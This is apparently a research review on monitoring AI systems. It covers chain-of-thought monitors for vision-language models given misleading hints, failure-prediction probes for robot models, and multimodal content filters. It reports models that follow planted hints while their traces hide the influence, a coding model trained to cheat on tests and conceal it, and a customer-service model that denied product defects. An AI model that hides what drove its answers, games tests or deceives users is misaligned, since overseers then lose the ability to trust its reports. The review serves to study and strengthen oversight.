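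The pattern that Sánchez Villegas and colleagues call "answer inertia" fits instruction-tuned models better than reasoning-trained ones. On text-dominant problems, the reasoning-trained Qwen3-VL-8B corrected 185 of its 309 initially wrong answers. Part of this gain may reflect an artificially low starting point, because the model first had to answer without the reasoning it was trained to do, and only 29% of those answers were right.

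### Hints that contradict the image

The team then tested whether a monitor could tell what had led a model to its answer. They used the vision-only MathVerse problems and added a text hint that pointed to a wrong option. They presented the hint as a Stanford professor's recommendation, the user's suggestion, a line of debugging output that gave away the reward, or an exam solution obtained by bribery. The image contained everything needed to solve the problem, so a model that switched to the hinted option was relying on text it should have ignored.

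The researchers tested two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-VL with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and two reasoning-trained models, Qwen3-VL-Thinking with 8 and 32 billion. Each model answered each problem ten times with the hint and ten times without it. The researchers kept only problems that a model solved more than half the time without a hint. All the hints except the debugging output consistently shifted answers toward the wrong option, and the professor's hint had more influence than the user's.

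The monitor, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, had two tasks. In the first, it received the hint along with the trace and judged whether the hint had influenced the answer. In the second, its instructions did not mention a hint, and it judged whether the model had based its answer on the image.

### Scoring the monitor

The score comes from *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), in which Melody Guan, Miles Wang and colleagues proposed it for models that handle only text. It combines sensitivity, which is the detection rate for influenced answers, with specificity, the share of uninfluenced ones that the monitor clears. Sensitivity is hard to measure because a model may choose the hinted option by accident, and nobody can tell from a single answer whether the hint was responsible. The score therefore compares runs with and without the hint. As *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness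 and Monitorability* (2026) sets it out,

effect share = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁,

sensitivity = min(1, f / effect share),

score = sensitivity × √(c₀·c₁).

Here p₁ and p₀ are the shares of runs that end in the hinted answer with and without the hint. The monitor flags a share f of the hinted answers when the hint is present. It correctly clears a share c₀ of the runs without a hint, and a share c₁ of the runs in which the hint was present but the model chose another answer.

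Suppose a model picks the hinted option in 50% of runs with the hint and 10% without it. The hint then accounts for at least 80% of the hinted answers. A monitor that flags 60% of the hinted answers has a sensitivity of 60/80 = 75%, and if it also clears 90% of both kinds of uninfluenced run, it scores 0.75 × 0.9 ≈ 0.68. A perfect monitor scores 1. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues give 0.25 as the score for guessing, which is what a coin flip would get if the hint caused every hinted answer, but in this example a coin flip would score about 0.31.

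The correction for accidents can also make the score too high. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) proves that the sensitivity term is an upper bound on the share of influenced answers that the monitor catches. Suppose the hint caused 80 of 100 hinted answers and the monitor flagged 60. If all 60 were among the 80, the monitor caught 75% of the influenced answers. But the 60 could also include all 20 accidental ones, in which case it caught only 40 of the 80, or 50%. A higher score after a change to the model therefore does not prove that the monitor has become better at finding influenced answers.

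### Longer reasoning can hide reliance on text

For the instruction-tuned models, the monitor did better when it judged whether the answer relied on the image than when it looked for the hint. These models rarely mentioned the hint, but their short traces often contradicted their answers. In one case, Qwen2.5-VL-7B calculated an angle of 55°, wrote that no option matched, and chose 90°, the hinted answer. When the monitor looked for the hint, it classified the model as having ignored it. When it judged reliance on the image, it flagged the answer because nothing in the reasoning supported 90°.

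The pattern reversed for the reasoning-trained models, which mentioned hints more often, so a monitor that knew the hint could find it in the trace. Without that knowledge, the monitor often mistook a long, coherent trace for reasoning based on the image. In one example, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking worked out the correct length of a tangent from the diagram, checked it by a second method and then gave the professor's wrong answer. The monitor judged this answer to be based on the image because most of the trace was about the diagram.

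The monitor made that last mistake even though the model wrote openly that it would follow the professor. Its instructions also told it to flag answers that contradict the model's own observations. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three problems: traces that lack the necessary information, traces that contain it in a form that is hard to understand, and monitors that misjudge a clear trace. Only the third problem applies here, and a better monitor could fix it.

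There is little evidence on better monitors. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues tried GPT-5.4-mini as a stronger monitor on only one hint and two models, and it scored about the same as Qwen3-VL-32B. InternVL3-38B did worse at judging reliance on the image for all four models. The main experiment tested only open models of modest size on multiple-choice geometry and similar problems. Free-form answers, which have no fixed options to compare, could be harder or easier to monitor.

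An operator seldom knows in advance which piece of text will mislead a deployed model. But the operator has the prompt, and could have the monitor ask about each piece of text that accompanies the image, such as an old report attached to a new X-ray. This might recover some of the advantage of knowing the hint, though it would cost more and could raise more false alarms. It would not help with text inside the image. Most hints had a similar effect when the researchers moved them into the image, and the subtle debugging hint had a reliable effect only there.

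### Influences that models do not mention

In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) tested 12 models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5. They asked the models which of two objects in a photograph was closer to the camera, and added cues that should not matter to the text (such as a hint or an asterisk beside an option) or to the image (such as a thicker box around one object). GPT-4.1 then judged whether each model's written reasoning gave the cue as a reason for the answer.

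Models trained to reason with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, cited textual hints as a reason far more often than the other models, which almost never did. Even the models trained this way mentioned visual cues less often than textual hints, and they hardly ever mentioned a box's thickness or whether an object was on the left or right.

In Waterbirds, a collection of photographs, models must tell water birds from land birds when the background may be misleading. Qwen2.5-VL-3B correctly classified 93% of birds shown against their usual background but only 34% of those shown against the wrong one. The share of reasoning traces that gave the background as a reason ranged from 41% to 94% across the 12 models.

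The CelebA task is to say whether a celebrity has blond hair. Eleven of the 12 models were less accurate on blond men and non-blond women than on everyone else, which suggests that they used gender as a clue. Many traces mentioned gender, but no more than 1% of any model's traces gave it as a reason. Balasubramanian and colleagues suspect that models give reasons that sound acceptable, such as a lake behind a duck, and leave out those that don't, but they haven't tested this explanation. Someone monitoring a model through its traces may therefore see one bias clearly and miss another entirely.

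*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) reports a similar problem with implicit nudges. In two of its three settings, the monitor rarely flagged their influence because the trace rarely showed any sign of it.

One indirect warning sign, suggested by Balasubramanian and colleagues, is reasoning that leads toward one answer and then abruptly ends in another. Checking for this would have caught the 90° answer above, but they found it less often when the misleading cue was visual, and it can produce false alarms. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) started models' traces with misleading reasoning and found that many correct final answers contradicted the trace. The models that best resisted the misleading start were also the most inconsistent, even on ordinary questions.

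In Zhao and colleagues' training runs, reinforcement learning raised accuracy but could make the reasoning trace less consistent with the answer. The closed models they tested were more consistent than the open ones and often acknowledged misleading text, so results from small open models may understate how well trace monitoring would work on the strongest systems. A monitor may also lack access to the full trace. When Balasubramanian and colleagues ran their tests, OpenAI supplied only a summary of o4-mini's reasoning, and a summary may leave out the sentence a monitor needs.

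### Writing "let me check the image" without checking

When a model writes that it will look at the image again, a monitor might take that as a good sign. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models really do look again. They let a model reason about one image, added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again", and replaced the image with a similar one that had a different correct answer. A model that looked again should have noticed the change.

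The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-32B scored 48.3 points lower when the second image appeared partway through than when it saw that image from the start. The instruction-tuned version lost 17.9 points. The largest reasoning model in the family, with 235 billion parameters, fell from 88.8% to 34.1%, but its accuracy rose back to 85.4% when the user asked it to check again in a separate message. An operator who doubts an answer may therefore learn more by sending such a message than by searching the written reasoning for signs that the model checked carefully.

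Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, tested ten open reasoning models on questions that each model could answer without interference. They kept the image the same but put one false sentence at the start of the reasoning trace, such as a wrong color for a wall. On natural photographs, the models answered correctly in 50% of cases, compared with 94% after a neutral sentence. Accuracy after the false sentence rose to 86% when the researchers replaced the image with a written description. The models recovered more often on charts (69%) and mathematics (78%) than on photographs, because a false value there is more likely to contradict something else in the problem.

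Traces that ended in the false answer almost never mentioned the conflict with the image. In more than half of the recoveries, the model used the correct fact without acknowledging the false sentence. Of 2,914 traces whose reasoning settled on the false answer, 742 still ended with the right one, so a monitor that judged answers by the reasoning alone would classify those 742 as wrong. Starting the false sentence with "Looking at the image" made models even less likely to correct it, so this phrase is poor evidence that a claim comes from the image.

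### Giving the monitor the image

A monitor needs to see the image to recognize a false description of it. Uppaal and colleagues tested monitors that see the image, split a model's written reasoning into steps, pick out the steps that describe the image and judge whether each description is accurate. Two people did the same for 300 samples from a set of mathematics, science and everyday images. The best monitor, Claude 4 Sonnet, agreed closely with them on which steps described the image (a correlation of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement) but less closely on whether the descriptions were accurate (0.69). Asking Claude to describe the image before judging the steps had raised the second figure slightly, from 0.66. An older open model, LLaVA-NeXT, reached only 0.45 on accuracy.

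Seeing the image would have helped a monitor with the crossed lines, where both models described the angles wrongly. It would have helped less with the tangent, where the model read the diagram correctly and then followed the professor. The image mainly helps a monitor check whether a description is true, which is a different task from finding out whether the description determined the answer. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues do not state whether their monitor received the image along with the problem and the trace. Running the same monitor on the same traces with and without the image would directly test how much it helps.

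Rerunning the model may be a better way to find out what determined an answer. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues measured the influence of a hint by comparing answers with and without it, and an operator can run the same comparison with an old report or a caption that the model should not need. If removing the text consistently changes the answer over several runs, the text influenced it, regardless of what the trace contains. This doesn't work when the text is an essential part of the question.

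### Training models to write more revealing traces

Anwar and colleagues show that training can make traces more useful to monitors, although they worked with text models and text tasks, not images. Their method rewards a model when its trace helps to predict its output. For each prompt, the model produces several traces and outputs. The reward for output oᵢ with trace zᵢ is

r = (1/|oᵢ|) · [log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) · Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ))],

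where x is the prompt, |oᵢ| the length of the output in tokens, n the number of traces and π the probability that the model assigns to the output. Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 after each of three others. The average is 0.35, and the bracket equals ln(0.8/0.35) ≈ 0.83. If the output were equally likely after all four traces, the reward would be zero, because reading the trace would not help anyone predict it.

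The training concentrates on the least informative traces. It also penalizes the model if a given trace starts leading to different outputs, to discourage it from inventing a private code. The training uses no monitor, so the model does not learn to evade a particular one.

In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues started with a coding model that had learned to cheat on tests and hide it. A monitor flagged 1.4% of its cheating solutions before the new training and 37.4% afterward. False alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%, and the share of solutions that cheated fell from 86.3% to 26.6%. A model that the researchers rewarded simply for writing more had traces of about the same length, but the monitor flagged only 3.9% of its cheating, so longer traces do not explain the result. In another experiment, with a customer-service model that had learned to deny product defects, the monitor's detection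 rate on deceptive answers rose from 39.5% to 93.1%.

These are large gains, but the coding monitor still missed more than 60% of the cheating that remained. Anwar and colleagues also leave open whether the gains would last if the model were trained further or deliberately tried to evade monitoring.

A more specific problem with images is that the reward depends on how well the trace predicts the output, not on whether the trace is true. A model that writes "the professor says C, so C" would earn a high reward, and a monitor could easily spot the influence. But a model that follows the professor and invents a measurement to justify C could earn just as much, because its trace would also predict the answer perfectly. That trace would mislead a monitor about where the answer came from.

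Lyu and colleagues trained models on images, using examples in which a model checks a false sentence against the picture and corrects it. On new questions, InternVL3.5-8B's recovery rate rose from 61.1% to 88.4%, while similar training without false sentences raised it to only 69.6%. The model also improved on false sentences that began with "Looking at the image", although the training had included none of these. But they measured whether the model reached the right answer, not whether a monitor could tell from its written reasoning what the answer depended on.

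## Can a robot's failures be predicted before they happen?

Monitors can predict many robot failures on tasks like those in their training data, but far fewer on new tasks. Timing matters more for robots than for written answers because a robot acts on its model's output several times a second. To prevent a failure such as dropping a cup, the alarm has to come before it happens. A wrong answer about an X-ray does no harm until someone acts on it, so an alarm that arrives with the answer is early enough.

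### When a failure begins

To judge whether an alarm was early, someone has to decide when the failure began. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) define failure onset as the moment when the robot makes an obvious mistake or gets so stuck that someone needs to step in. They used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to find this moment in videos of failed attempts, for about one cent each.

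For *SAFE* (2025), which introduced a monitor of the same name, human annotators marked when they would have taken over from the robot. A robot that freezes may start moving again, and one that keeps missing an object may grasp it on the next try, so the annotators waited a few seconds or a few tries before marking a failure. If an attempt looked fine but ran out of time, they marked its end.

The early detection rate is the share of failures for which the monitor raises an alarm at or before the failure's onset. If a monitor raises an alarm during 80 of 100 failed attempts, but only 50 of those alarms come by the onset, its detection rate is 80% and its early detection rate is 50%. An alarm at the onset counts as early, even though it may leave no time to prevent the mistake.

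The early detection rate depends on the threshold, so Podolinsky and colleagues plot it against the false-alarm rate and average it over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. They stop at 40% because a monitor that interrupts a larger share of successful attempts would be impractical. A perfect monitor scores 100 on this early-detection area. A monitor that raised alarms at random would flag the same share of failed and successful attempts, so its detection rate would equal its false-alarm rate and average 20% over this range. Its expected score is at most 20, because some of those alarms would come after the onset, too late to count as early detections.

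### Reading the robot model's hidden state

SAFE monitors vision-language-action models such as OpenVLA, π₀ and π₀-FAST. Its developers ran each model on a range of tasks and recorded which attempts succeeded. At every step they saved the model's hidden state, a long list of numbers from the last layer, just before the model turns it into a movement. They then trained a small probe to give high scores to hidden states from failed attempts and low scores to those from successful ones.

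The probe comes in two versions. SAFE-MLP gives each step a value between 0 and 1 and keeps a running total. SAFE-LSTM uses a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier steps. Both add less than a millisecond to each step.

SAFE-MLP's score is a running total, so it rises even when the robot is doing well. A constant threshold low enough to catch early failures would eventually stop many successful attempts too. SAFE therefore uses functional conformal prediction, which sets a threshold that changes over time.

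Suppose the scores of successful attempts average 2 at step 10 and 8 at step 40, with typical spreads of 0.5 and 2. For each of 19 other successful attempts, the operator subtracts the average from the score at every step, divides by the spread at that step, and keeps the largest result. The largest of these 19 numbers becomes the multiplier. If it is 3, the threshold is 2 + 3 × 0.5 = 3.5 at step 10 and 8 + 3 × 2 = 14 at step 40.

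A new successful attempt that is exchangeable with those 19 has at most a 5% chance of crossing this threshold. The 5% limit applies to the whole attempt, so checking at every step doesn't add to the false-alarm rate. Like other conformal thresholds, this one doesn't limit the share of failures that the monitor misses.

In some tests of robot monitors, the length of an attempt reveals whether it failed. LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks, ends an attempt as soon as the robot succeeds, while failed attempts run to the time limit, so a monitor could separate the two perfectly just by counting steps. SAFE removed this advantage by scoring every attempt at a task only over the length of the shortest one.

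SAFE-MLP's average AUC over four simulated tests was 81% on tasks from its training set and 78% on unseen tasks, where the best competing method reached 74%. On a real robot arm, SAFE-MLP's AUC fell from 87% on training tasks to 64% on unseen tasks. Random guessing gives 50%. The developers suggest that failures looked less alike on the real robot because its tasks were more varied.

False alarms also became harder to control on unseen tasks. With thresholds set on familiar tasks, SAFE's false-alarm rate stayed close to its target in two of five tests and exceeded it in the other three.

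For π₀-FAST in simulation, SAFE-MLP flagged 40% of the failures after the first step. The robot had hardly moved by then, so the score probably reflected how hard the task or the starting position was. The alarm is still useful because the operator can cancel the attempt. But it depends on what the probe has learned about which situations are difficult, which may not apply to a new task.

### Which part of a failed attempt to learn from

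SAFE labels every step of a failed attempt as a failure, including the steps before anything went wrong. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) argues that this teaches the probe to treat normal behavior as failure. Marking when the failure begins in every attempt would solve the problem, but doing this by hand takes a lot of work.

FailureSpot reduces this work by starting with rough labels computed from the robot's planned movements. These models usually plan several movements ahead and then revise the plan. A large disagreement between consecutive plans, or unusually large movements, can indicate that the model has lost control. After training on the rough labels, the probe selects the attempts where its predictions are least certain, and people mark the onset of failure only in those. In the main tests, people marked about two dozen attempts at most.

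Most of the probe's performance came from the human labels. For π₀, a probe trained only on the rough labels had an average AUC of 34% at telling failing moments from normal ones, worse than guessing. After training on the human labels, the same probe reached 93%. Ma and colleagues found that π₀ often fails by repeating the same unsuccessful grasp. Its plans stay consistent when this happens, so the rough labels probably marked many of these failures as normal.

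On unseen tasks, FailureSpot's better version scored 91% for π₀, compared with 77% for the best alternative. It was slightly ahead for π₀-FAST and slightly behind for OpenVLA. All these tests were run in simulation.

In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) train the probe without labels for when a failure begins. They train it so that its highest score in a failed attempt exceeds its highest score in a successful one, wherever those peaks occur. They then take the sharpest rise in score within a failed attempt as the likely start of the failure, and train the probe to give higher scores after that point than before it.

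Podolinsky and colleagues took almost the opposite approach to FailureSpot when training their monitor, VLA-TuG. They labeled every step up to the onset as a failure and left out every step after it. They argue that training on hidden states from after a cup is dropped teaches the probe to recognize a dropped cup, when it needs to recognize a cup that is about to fall. To test this, they trained the same network with four kinds of labels. The table shows the early-detection area on unseen tasks from LIBERO-X, a varied set of simulated tasks.

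| Steps labeled as failure | New tasks | New combinations | New skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steps up to the onset, with later steps left out | 40.2 | 47.0 | 39.0 |
| All steps of the failed attempt | 38.4 | 31.3 | 21.6 |
| The last few seconds before the onset, with later steps left out | 39.9 | 36.6 | 25.5 |
| The last few seconds before the onset and all later steps | 31.3 | 25.0 | 17.0 |

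In the first column, the choice of labels made little difference except in the last row. The choice mattered much more when tasks combined familiar skills and objects in new ways, or when the skill was new. On a smaller set of simulated tasks, the differences were mostly no larger than the variation between runs, and labeling all steps did slightly better for one robot model.

The two approaches may suit different purposes. Ma and colleagues measure how well a monitor recognizes a failure under way, so the probe needs examples of such failures. Podolinsky and colleagues count only alarms raised by the time the failure begins. Their own version of FailureSpot scored between 20 and 26 on unseen LIBERO-X tasks, hardly better than random alarms could. They rebuilt it from the paper because its code was not public, so differences between the two versions may explain some of the gap.

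### From new tasks to new skills

VLA-TuG's tests cover three degrees of novelty. In the mildest, the robot model attempts tasks that the probe has not seen, but similar tasks may be in the training data. In the second, the skill, the type of object and other task features are familiar, but their combination is new. In the third, a skill such as stacking objects or pushing a button is missing from the training data. The table compares early-detection areas on familiar and unseen tasks.

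| Test | VLA-TuG | SAFE-LSTM | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks | 67.9 → 40.2 | 64.6 → 40.4 | 69.6 → 30.6 |
| New combinations | 67.0 → 47.0 | 64.7 → 41.2 | 64.4 → 22.3 |
| New skills | 67.8 → 39.0 | 62.5 → 30.1 | 71.2 → 15.9 |
| Real robot, new task | 47.6 → 25.8 | 44.5 → 25.1 | 43.0 → 19.6 |

VLA-TuG's performance dropped about as much on new tasks as on new skills, so even mild novelty hurt it. SAFE-LSTM performed as well as VLA-TuG on new tasks, but its performance dropped much more on new skills.

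Results on familiar tasks are a poor basis for choosing a monitor, as the last column shows. The method in that column compares a hidden state's distance from earlier failures with its distance from earlier successes. In the new-skill test, it was the best method on familiar tasks but scored below the limit for random alarms on the new skills.

VLA-TuG also predicts the type of failure, such as a missed grasp or the wrong object, so that the response can fit the problem. On new skills, its top three predictions included the true type in 56% of cases, averaged over types, compared with 43% for random guessing. In one demonstration, the system paused a real robot that was about to miss a toy mushroom, moved the wrist camera toward the mushroom and let the model continue. The robot then picked it up. Podolinsky and colleagues did not measure how often such corrections succeed.

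### Limiting false alarms and early misses together

An operator who needs to prevent accidents wants to limit missed failures as well as false alarms. Podolinsky and colleagues set a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum early detection rate, then use a method called Learn-then-Test to look for a constant threshold that meets both.

For each candidate threshold, they count the false alarms among successful calibration attempts and the failures with no early alarm. They then calculate how likely counts this low would be if the true rates were right at the limits. A threshold can pass only if this probability is at most 0.25% for both counts. The cutoff is this strict because they try many thresholds.

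Suppose the limit on false alarms is 10% and the calibration set contains 66 successful attempts, the smallest number in the main experiments. If a threshold produces no false alarms, the probability of that result at a true false-alarm rate of 10% is 0.9⁶⁶, or about 0.1%, and the threshold passes this part of the test. If it produces one false alarm, the probability of seeing one or fewer is about 0.8%, and the threshold fails.

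There is at least a 90% probability that every threshold that passes meets both targets on new attempts that are exchangeable with the calibration set. If none passes, the operator knows before release that the monitor can't support those targets. Podolinsky and colleagues ran the procedure 14 times, dividing the data differently each time. With a 10% limit on false alarms, no threshold passed in any run. With limits from 15% to 50%, no threshold passed in 4 to 7 of the 14 runs.

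The targets that passed were modest. With false alarms limited to 20%, the procedure could guarantee an early detection rate of only 35% in half of the runs. Guaranteeing a 65% rate required accepting up to 50% false alarms.

Both targets held on new attempts at familiar tasks in every run that had produced a threshold. The formal guarantee does not cover unseen tasks. On those tasks, the false-alarm target held in only 40 to 86% of the same runs, depending on the target, and the early-detection target held in 57 to 90%.

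With the same false-alarm targets of 15 to 50%, the other two calibration methods did worse on unseen tasks. Max-conformal prediction, which sets a constant threshold from the highest score in each successful attempt, met its target in at most 21% of runs, and functional conformal prediction did so in at most 29%. Learn-then-Test found no threshold for a 10% target, which max-conformal prediction met in 50% of runs and functional conformal prediction met in 36%. Podolinsky and colleagues applied all three methods to the same probe. The table shows average results for some of the targets.

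| Method and false-alarm target | False alarms, familiar tasks | False alarms, unseen tasks | Early detection, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn-then-Test, 20% | 10.4% | 15.5% | 37.0% |
| Max-conformal, 20% | 19.2% | 37.2% | 61.8% |
| Functional conformal, 20% | 18.0% | 30.7% | 47.0% |
| Max-conformal, 10% | 9.3% | 15.6% | 35.3% |

Much of Learn-then-Test's advantage seems to come from its conservative thresholds, which produced about half as many false alarms on familiar tasks as the target allowed and so left room for an increase on unseen tasks. Max-conformal prediction with a 10% target gave almost the same results as Learn-then-Test with a 20% target, though the comparison is not exact because the first row covers only the 7 runs that produced a threshold. An operator could get similar protection by choosing a stricter target with the simpler method, but would have no limit on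 early misses and no warning when the targets cannot be met.

Max-conformal prediction also met its false-alarm target in only 57 to 71% of runs on familiar tasks. This is consistent with its guarantee, which holds only on average over calibration sets, and the average rates in the table are close to their targets.

The figures for unseen tasks come from fewer independent tests than there were runs. The three runs with new tasks all used the same unseen tasks, and so did the three with new combinations. That leaves ten different sets of unseen tasks, and Podolinsky and colleagues describe their results as trends.

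### Calibrating on altered scenes and instructions

Another way to prepare for new conditions is to include some of them in the training and calibration data. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) does this for SAFE by adding distracting objects to the scene or rewording the instruction without changing the task. Because the robot's movements may change under these conditions, *SAFECAST* runs the robot model again and adds the new attempts to SAFE's data.

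They tested the resulting monitor under further changes, using *LIBERO-Plus* in simulation and introducing new objects and tasks, clutter, different lighting and new starting positions on a real arm. The table shows F1, which balances missed failures against false alarms, averaged over nine thresholds from strict to loose. The first row is for a monitor that predicts failure every time.

| Method | π₀, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated | π₀, real | π₀-FAST, real |
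|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict failure | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Altered attempts in training only | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Altered attempts in calibration only | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST (both) | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST improved on SAFE in all four settings, and most of the gain in F1 came from training on the altered attempts. But for π₀ on the real robot, always predicting failure gives an F1 of 0.73, much higher than either monitor's F1 averaged over strict and loose thresholds. Even at its best threshold, SAFECAST reached only 0.67.

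A monitor that always predicts failure is useless, since it would stop every attempt. It can still have a high F1, because F1 doesn't count the successful attempts that a monitor correctly lets continue. If a share p of attempts fails, always predicting failure has an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), so a value of 0.73 implies that about 58% of the test attempts failed. When failures are that common, a monitor with a low F1 is usually missing many of them.

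The usual AUC benchmark of 0.5 for random guessing doesn't apply here, because Rajaprakash and colleagues measure the area only over the range of false-alarm rates that their thresholds produced. If that range were 0 to 60%, a perfect monitor would score 0.60 and random alarms 0.18. For π₀ on the real robot, AUC rose from 0.26 with SAFE to 0.38 with SAFECAST, and these low figures don't mean that the monitors did worse than guessing. A method can also gain area because its thresholds cover a wider range, so differences in AUC don't reliably show which method is better.

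Changing both images and instructions gave the best F1 in simulation. For OpenVLA, the highest F1 was 0.96 with both kinds of change and 0.92 with visual changes alone. But adding new lighting, table textures and sentence structures generally gave a lower F1 than using distracting objects and rewordings alone.

Simulated attempts can also partly make up for a shortage of real ones. A probe trained in simulation and calibrated on real attempts had an F1 of 0.52 on the real robot, compared with 0.48 for one that used only real data.

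Including altered attempts makes the calibration set more like the conditions the robot will face, but not exchangeable with them. The false-alarm target may not hold in a kitchen with a kind of clutter that the altered scenes did not include.

### Evidence from real robots

The most encouraging real-robot results come from Park and colleagues, who tested their monitor on a robot arm with two sets of tasks, one using cubes and one using kitchen objects. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of successful attempts without an alarm. On the cube tasks, SAFE-MLP fell from 99% on familiar tasks to 80% on unseen ones, while their monitor fell only from 97% to 91%. On the kitchen tasks, their monitor scored 97% on both. Balanced accuracy counts alarms raised after a failure has begun, but their monitor also had the highest scores on a second measure that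 penalizes late alarms.

In simulation, Park and colleagues also tried a general vision-language model that judged from camera images whether the robot was failing. It was less accurate than their probe (71% against 84%) and took 2.3 seconds per judgment. A step on Podolinsky and colleagues' real robot lasts 0.12 seconds, so each judgment would take about 20 steps.

VLA-TuG's lead over SAFE-LSTM on the real robot was less than one point, which is too small to rely on, and it disappeared when Podolinsky and colleagues moved every failure onset one second later. The same change did not alter the ranking in simulation on LIBERO-X.

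The real-robot samples are small. SAFE's tests used 780 attempts at 13 tasks, with equal numbers of successes and failures by design, and VLA-TuG's used 399 attempts at 8 tasks. Even fewer successful attempts are left for calibration. SAFECAST's baseline for the real π₀ had 14 successes, and the altered scenes and instructions added 9. If a designer uses the highest of 14 scores as the threshold, the true false-alarm rate has about a 23% chance (0.9¹⁴) of exceeding 10%, even without any shift.

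On the real robot, VLA-TuG had 12 to 14 successful calibration attempts per run, and Podolinsky and colleagues reported no certified thresholds. Even with no false alarms in 14 successful attempts, their test could not have shown that the false-alarm rate was below about 35%.

An operator can restore the guarantee for a new task by collecting calibration attempts on that task. To support a 10% limit on false alarms with this test, the robot would need at least 57 successful attempts with no false alarms. Podolinsky and colleagues' robot succeeded in 36% of its attempts, so at that rate it would need about 160 attempts to get 57 successes. It would also need enough early alarms on the failed attempts to meet the other target.

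## Do filters for harmful content hold up across images, text and audio?

Filters for harmful content work well despite some changes, such as added background noise, but poorly with others, such as a new policy or a picture and a sentence that are harmful only in combination. These filters are monitors that screen what users send to a model and what the model returns. They look for content that breaks a rule, not for mistakes, so they may have to block an accurate answer.

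### What a filter receives and returns

Older filters are classifiers with a fixed list of categories. Many newer ones are guard models, which are language models trained to judge content. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model from NVIDIA with 4 billion parameters. The model takes the user's text, at most one image, the assistant's response if there is one, and a written policy. It labels the input and the response each as "safe" or "unsafe", and it can list the categories that the content violates. The default policy has 24 categories, including violence, privacy, fraud and malware, and a company can replace it with its own.

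The guard takes about 76 milliseconds to judge an image with text when it handles one request at a time. It can also write out its reasoning before giving a verdict, but this takes longer and does not reliably help. With reasoning, its F1 score rose from 72% to 83% under a policy for a game but fell from 86% to 73% under a policy for a film.

*OmniGuard* (2025) writes the task as

f(x | G) = (y, c, e),

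where x is any combination of text, images, video and audio, G is the policy, y the verdict, c the violated categories and e an explanation. The correct verdict depends on G as well as x, so a new policy can change it for the same image. This is a form of concept drift, though an unusually visible one, because the operator who rewrites the policy knows that it has changed.

### Harmless parts that are harmful together

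*The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a meme with the sentence "Love the way you smell today" over a picture of a skunk. Together they make an insult, but a filter that checks the picture and the sentence separately should pass both, because each also appears in harmless memes. The sentence is friendly over a picture of roses, and the skunk picture is harmless with the caption "skunks have a very particular smell".

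Adding the scores of separate text and image filters does not solve the problem. Another example puts "look how many people love you" over a tumbleweed. Suppose that swapping this sentence with the one in the earlier meme leaves two odd but harmless memes. The images and sentences are the same as before, so the two memes' total score stays the same. If both mean memes score above the threshold, at least one of the harmless memes must as well.

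A joint filter's output therefore has to depend on how the image and text combine, as in the test for shuffled captions described earlier. For the skunk meme, the filter has to recognize the skunk, connect it with the word "smell", and infer what the meme implies about the person it addresses.

Kiela and colleagues built a dataset of 10,000 memes, including hateful memes made harmless by changing the picture or caption. A text-only classifier had an AUC of 69.0%, and averaging its score with that of an image classifier raised this only to 69.3%. The best joint model had an AUC of 75.4%. Its accuracy was 69.5%, compared with 84.7% for people.

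Newer models still have this weakness. *VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 general-purpose models on 8,187 pairs of real images and text. Human annotators had rated each image, text and pair as safe, borderline or unsafe. The models' accuracy was around 90% when both parts were unsafe, but only 20 to 55% when two safe parts made an unsafe pair. In 34% of the errors analyzed, the model had classified the image and the text correctly on their own.

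When Palaskar and colleagues counted borderline pairs as safe, the best F1 was 74.6%, compared with 91% for people. The human figure is slightly inflated because each annotator's rating also counted toward the majority rating used as the correct answer.

*Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (Saha, Suresh et al., 2026) tested the same ability by changing only the caption of a harmful meme so that the meme became harmless. At best, a model classified both versions correctly in only 35% of pairs. Asking open models to describe the picture and the text separately before combining them raised their macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless memes) by 17.5 points on this test. On real internet memes, the same instruction helped some models and hurt others.

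*COMIC* (2026) points out that a harmless-looking image may become harmful only when the user asks for a particular action, such as translating text in it. The filter then has to identify which part of the image the request refers to.

### Generated images and unfamiliar memes

AI-generated images were an early test of how well filters handle changed inputs. For *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) labeled about 10,000 images, roughly half from the web and half AI-generated. Two classifiers trained on real images were worse at recognizing sexual content in the generated ones. F1 fell from 78% to 68% for NSFW_Detector and from 65% to 60% for NudeNet. MultiHeaded, which was trained on AI-generated images, improved from 69% to 82%.

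The two sets of images differ in content as well as origin, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of origin. But the opposite result for MultiHeaded suggests that a mismatch with the training images caused much of the decline. The classifiers trained on real images often missed unsafe content in an artistic style, and a small controlled test confirmed that style affected their classifications. GPT-4V, a general-purpose model, scored 71% on both sets across all categories.

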